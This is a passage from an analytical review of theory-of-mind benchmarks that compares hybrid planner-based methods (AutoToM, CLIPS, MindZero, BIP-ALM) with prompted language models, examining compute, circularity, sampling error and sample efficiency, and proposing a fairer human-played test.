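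Majority voting helps only on questions that a model tends to get right. Suppose a question has two options and the attempts are independent. If the model has a 60% chance of being right each time, the majority of 27 attempts is right about 85% of the time. With a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

GPT-4o answered 32.3% of MMToM-QA's goal questions correctly, and its mistakes look systematic, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers would more likely lower that score than raise it. Voting is more likely to help on BigToM's backward questions, where GPT-4o scored 62.8%, but it would change nothing if GPT-4o got the same questions wrong every time and the rest right. Extra computation alone is therefore a poor explanation of AutoToM's lead on MMToM-QA, but could explain some of its smaller lead on BigToM.

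MindZero comes closest to comparing models using equal computation at the time of answering. In the household test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues estimate that MindZero with Qwen3 4B used 201 trillion operations and the untrained model used 213 trillion. The speedups were 19.1% and 2.3% respectively, so the difference must come from training.

### When a planner plays the person

Hybrids assume that people act roughly as a planner would. According to the circularity objection, researchers make that assumption true when they use a planner to generate the behaviour, so hybrids may do better than they would with real people.

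It applies most strongly to MindZero's gridworld. The simulated person takes shortest paths and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 0.01, which corresponds to $\beta = 100$. In the evaluation, it also takes a random action 15% of the time. Suppose such a person stands midway between the two cupboards, and the random actions are spread evenly over five options (four directions and staying put). The probability of a step towards A is 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88 if A is the goal, and 0.03 if B is. With equal priors,

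$$P(A \mid \text{one step towards A}) = \frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.03} = 0.97$$

After a second step, the probability is above 0.99. Few real people reveal their intentions so quickly; for example, someone may walk over to cupboard A to look out of the window.

The random actions appeared only in the evaluation, so MindZero was tested on some behaviour it hadn't seen in training, but the regularities it had learned still held most of the time. In the assistance test, the simulated person also pauses after every move while carrying something, which gives any good helper more time to be useful.

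The objection applies to CLIPS in a milder form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems after watching how people communicate in exploratory studies. But the simulated person who finished each task followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, and stopped relying on the assistant only when the assistant's actions were ten times more likely to be random than helpful. In VirtualHome, the researchers also chose the prior for $\beta$ to suit the less efficient moves in their own problems. This affects the plan lengths more than the comparison with GPT-4V, which covered only the goal and the choice of keys or doors.

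A planner produced both the moves and the answer key for MMToM-QA. The LaBToM researchers devised the player's moves themselves, and ToMi, BigToM and Hi-ToM are stories whose characters' actions were not chosen by a planner. AutoToM's scores on those three therefore can't be explained by a match with a planner that generated the data. However, a method can fit a benchmark's template without using a planner. SymbolicToM, which records each character's beliefs in a graph, was built for ToMi's fixed sentence patterns, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it scored 98.6% on ToMi but 44.5% on Hi-ToM.

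### What human judges and participants can settle

The usual reply to the circularity objection is that people agree with the hybrids. On each of the 120 sampled MMToM-QA questions, most participants chose the answer in the key. CLIPS's goal judgements correlated with people's at 0.93. This agreement is good evidence that the planners' answers are sensible readings of the behaviour.

The raters judged moves that researchers or a planner had produced, so their agreement with the hybrids shows that people's interpretations of planner-like behaviour are similar to a hybrid's. It doesn't settle whether people behave like planners themselves. Testing that requires people to produce the behaviour, and only the BIP-ALM and MindZero studies included such a test.

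BIP-ALM led GPT-4V by 28 points when people steered the character and by 33 when the planner did. With 120 questions, the margin of error on the 28-point lead is about 12 points, so the 5-point drop could easily be chance. The lead didn't depend on a planner producing the moves, at least for the three people tested in this simulator.

MindZero was 1.4 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with simulated people but 3.7 points behind with the 12 students. The standard errors in the student test were 6.3 and 6.4 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

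AutoToM's test on the older psychology experiments is another check, because the standard is people's judgements rather than answers generated by a planner. The table gives the correlations with those judgements.

| | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination in a maze | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Food preferences | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
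| Beliefs about the trucks | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the mazes, where the figure can see everything, both reasoning models did at least as well as AutoToM. AutoToM led when the student couldn't see which truck was round the corner and might be wrong about it. The test had only thirteen scenes, and AutoToM's lead over Flash Thinking on beliefs was modest. Still, the pattern suggests that AutoToM's advantage in the truck scenes comes from handling hidden information, and a planner-made answer key can't explain that advantage.

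### How much could be chance

Sampling error is a separate worry from fairness, and it is easier to calculate. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, and GPT-4V scored 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08. If the two are independent, the difference and its standard error are

$$0.74 - 0.29 = 0.45, \qquad \sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.09$$

A 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.63. Both systems faced the same 30 problems, so the scores aren't truly independent, and comparing them problem by problem would probably give a narrower interval. (GPT-4V's standard error is what 30 right-or-wrong answers would produce, which fits the reading of its 0.29 as the share of problems it got right.)

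The gap is therefore real for problems like these. But the interval is calculated as if the 30 problems were a random sample from a larger set, when the researchers designed them to be ambiguous in particular ways.

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 83.0% and GPT-4o 44.0%, each on 600 questions. The difference is 39 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17 + 0.44 \times 0.56}{600}} \approx 0.025$$

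The gap is 39 points, plus or minus 5. The 600 questions come from only 134 videos, and a system that misreads a video may get several questions about it wrong. In the worst case, where a system gets either all or none of the questions about each video right, the margin of error grows to about 11 points, which is still much smaller than the gap.

The paper's first version reported 75.5% for AutoToM, a difference of 31.5 points, again plus or minus about 5. The score rose by 7.5 points between versions, more than the margin of error on the comparison. Changes in how researchers set up a hybrid can therefore affect its score more than which questions happen to be in the test.

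On BigToM, by contrast, AutoToM led GPT-4o by 4.5 points, plus or minus 3 on the benchmark's 1,200 questions. It tied with o3-mini at high effort, with 1,043 correct answers each, and beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by seven questions. The average advantage for hybrids would depend mostly on how many benchmarks resembled MMToM-QA and how many resembled BigToM.

### Three kinds of sample efficiency

A claim that one approach is more "sample efficient" can mean that it needs fewer observations, fewer training examples, or less computation per answer. An approach can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

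Inferring a goal from early observations, before it is clear, matters most to an assistant that has to help in time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured this by tracking how accurate each model's guesses were as a task progressed. MindZero did far better than the others in the gridworld, but the gridworld also had the most predictable simulated person and the extra rule in MindZero's prompt. In the household, the much larger models came closer to matching it.

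The maze task that Zhang and colleagues used for AutoToM also required updated guesses as the figure moved, and the two reasoning models matched people slightly better than AutoToM did on that task. CLIPS updates its beliefs after every action too, but the main comparison with GPT-4V measured their inferences only once, after the instruction, so it can't show which of them would have needed fewer moves to infer the goal. The household speedups depend partly on early inference, but also on the helper's planner and on how steady the guesses are.

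Prompted models, AutoToM, LIMP and ThoughtTracing don't need training examples from a new task, but BIP-ALM and MindZero do. CLIPS used only 18 sample wordings in the gridworld and 12 in VirtualHome, because its developers had supplied by hand much of what another system would have to learn. Counts of training examples leave out the hours that work took, as well as the huge amount of text used to train GPT-4o and Gemini.

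MindZero also needs few examples of behaviour because it gets a lot of feedback on each, which takes a lot of computation. For household assistance it trained on just 968 steps, but it went through them 20 times and made 32 attempts at each step on each pass, or about 620,000 attempts in total. The evaluator, which has 235 billion parameters, judged up to ten goals in every attempt.

Plain prompting uses the least computation per answer among methods that use the same model, and explicit hybrids use a lot. AutoToM counts calls and tokens, ThoughtTracing counts output tokens, and MindZero estimates operations. These measures aren't interchangeable, and token counts leave out planning done without a language model. When CLIPS updated a plan in the gridworld, it could search up to 262,144 nodes from each neighbouring state, and a token count would include none of that search.

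MindZero uses far less computation per answer than AutoToM, but it must answer many questions before the savings offset its training. On MMToM-QA with Qwen3 4B, it saves about 165 trillion operations per question. Training makes 20 passes over 4,866 examples, with 32 attempts per example in each pass, for a total of about 3.1 million attempts. If each attempt takes as much computation as an answer (13 trillion operations), generating them all uses as much as MindZero saves over roughly 245,000 questions. Running the evaluator and updating the model add to the training computation, while reusing the work on a shared prompt would reduce it. A product with many users would quickly reach 245,000 questions, but a research project might never do so.

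### A test that would meet the objections

A better test would have people play Doors, Keys & Gems themselves. Each participant would receive a target gem by lot, and earn more for reaching it sooner. They would choose their own moves and write their own instructions. The experimenters would then know the true goal without relying on a planner or a rater, and the behaviour would include real people's detours and changes of mind. To cover beliefs as well, the experimenters could hide keys in boxes in some games and ask participants where they expected to find them.

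Every system would get the same text map with coordinates, the same record of moves and the same instructions. Any assumption built into a hybrid, such as the list of goals or the cost of each action, would also go into the prompt. A single current reasoning model would then do the task in five ways:

1. It answers directly.
2. It reasons at length before answering.
3. It answers many times, and the share of answers for each gem becomes that gem's probability.
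4. It supplies the action likelihoods for a Bayesian calculation.
5. It interprets the instructions, while a planner supplies the action likelihoods.

Every method except direct answering would have the same budget per update. The budget should be measured in money or in seconds on stated hardware, so that it includes the planner's search. Running the test at two or three budgets would show whether a hybrid's lead disappears when the prompted model is given more time to generate its reasoning.

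After every move, each version would give a probability for every gem. The main score would be the logarithm of the probability given to the true gem, which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong one. A second score would count the moves before the true gem's probability reached, say, 80% and stayed above it, which directly measures the first kind of sample efficiency.

The test would need to be much larger than the existing ones. At around 80% accuracy, detecting a five-point difference four times out of five takes about 1,000 games, or fewer if the analysis compares the systems game by game. With 30 games, the difference would have to be close to 30 points to be detected as often. A thousand games is feasible, since 100 people could play ten each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people just to rate their problems. The analysis would have to account for each person's habits, which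 make ten games by one person less informative than ten by different people.

The hybrid's developers and a team that specialises in prompting would each prepare their own system using the same practice games. A third group would keep the test games secret and run both systems on them. Some test games would also use a new rule, such as reusable keys, which both teams would learn about only at the end. The organisers would record how many hours each team spent adapting. If a hybrid still won under these conditions, its lead couldn't come from a better map, a stronger language model, a larger budget or a person who behaves like a planner.
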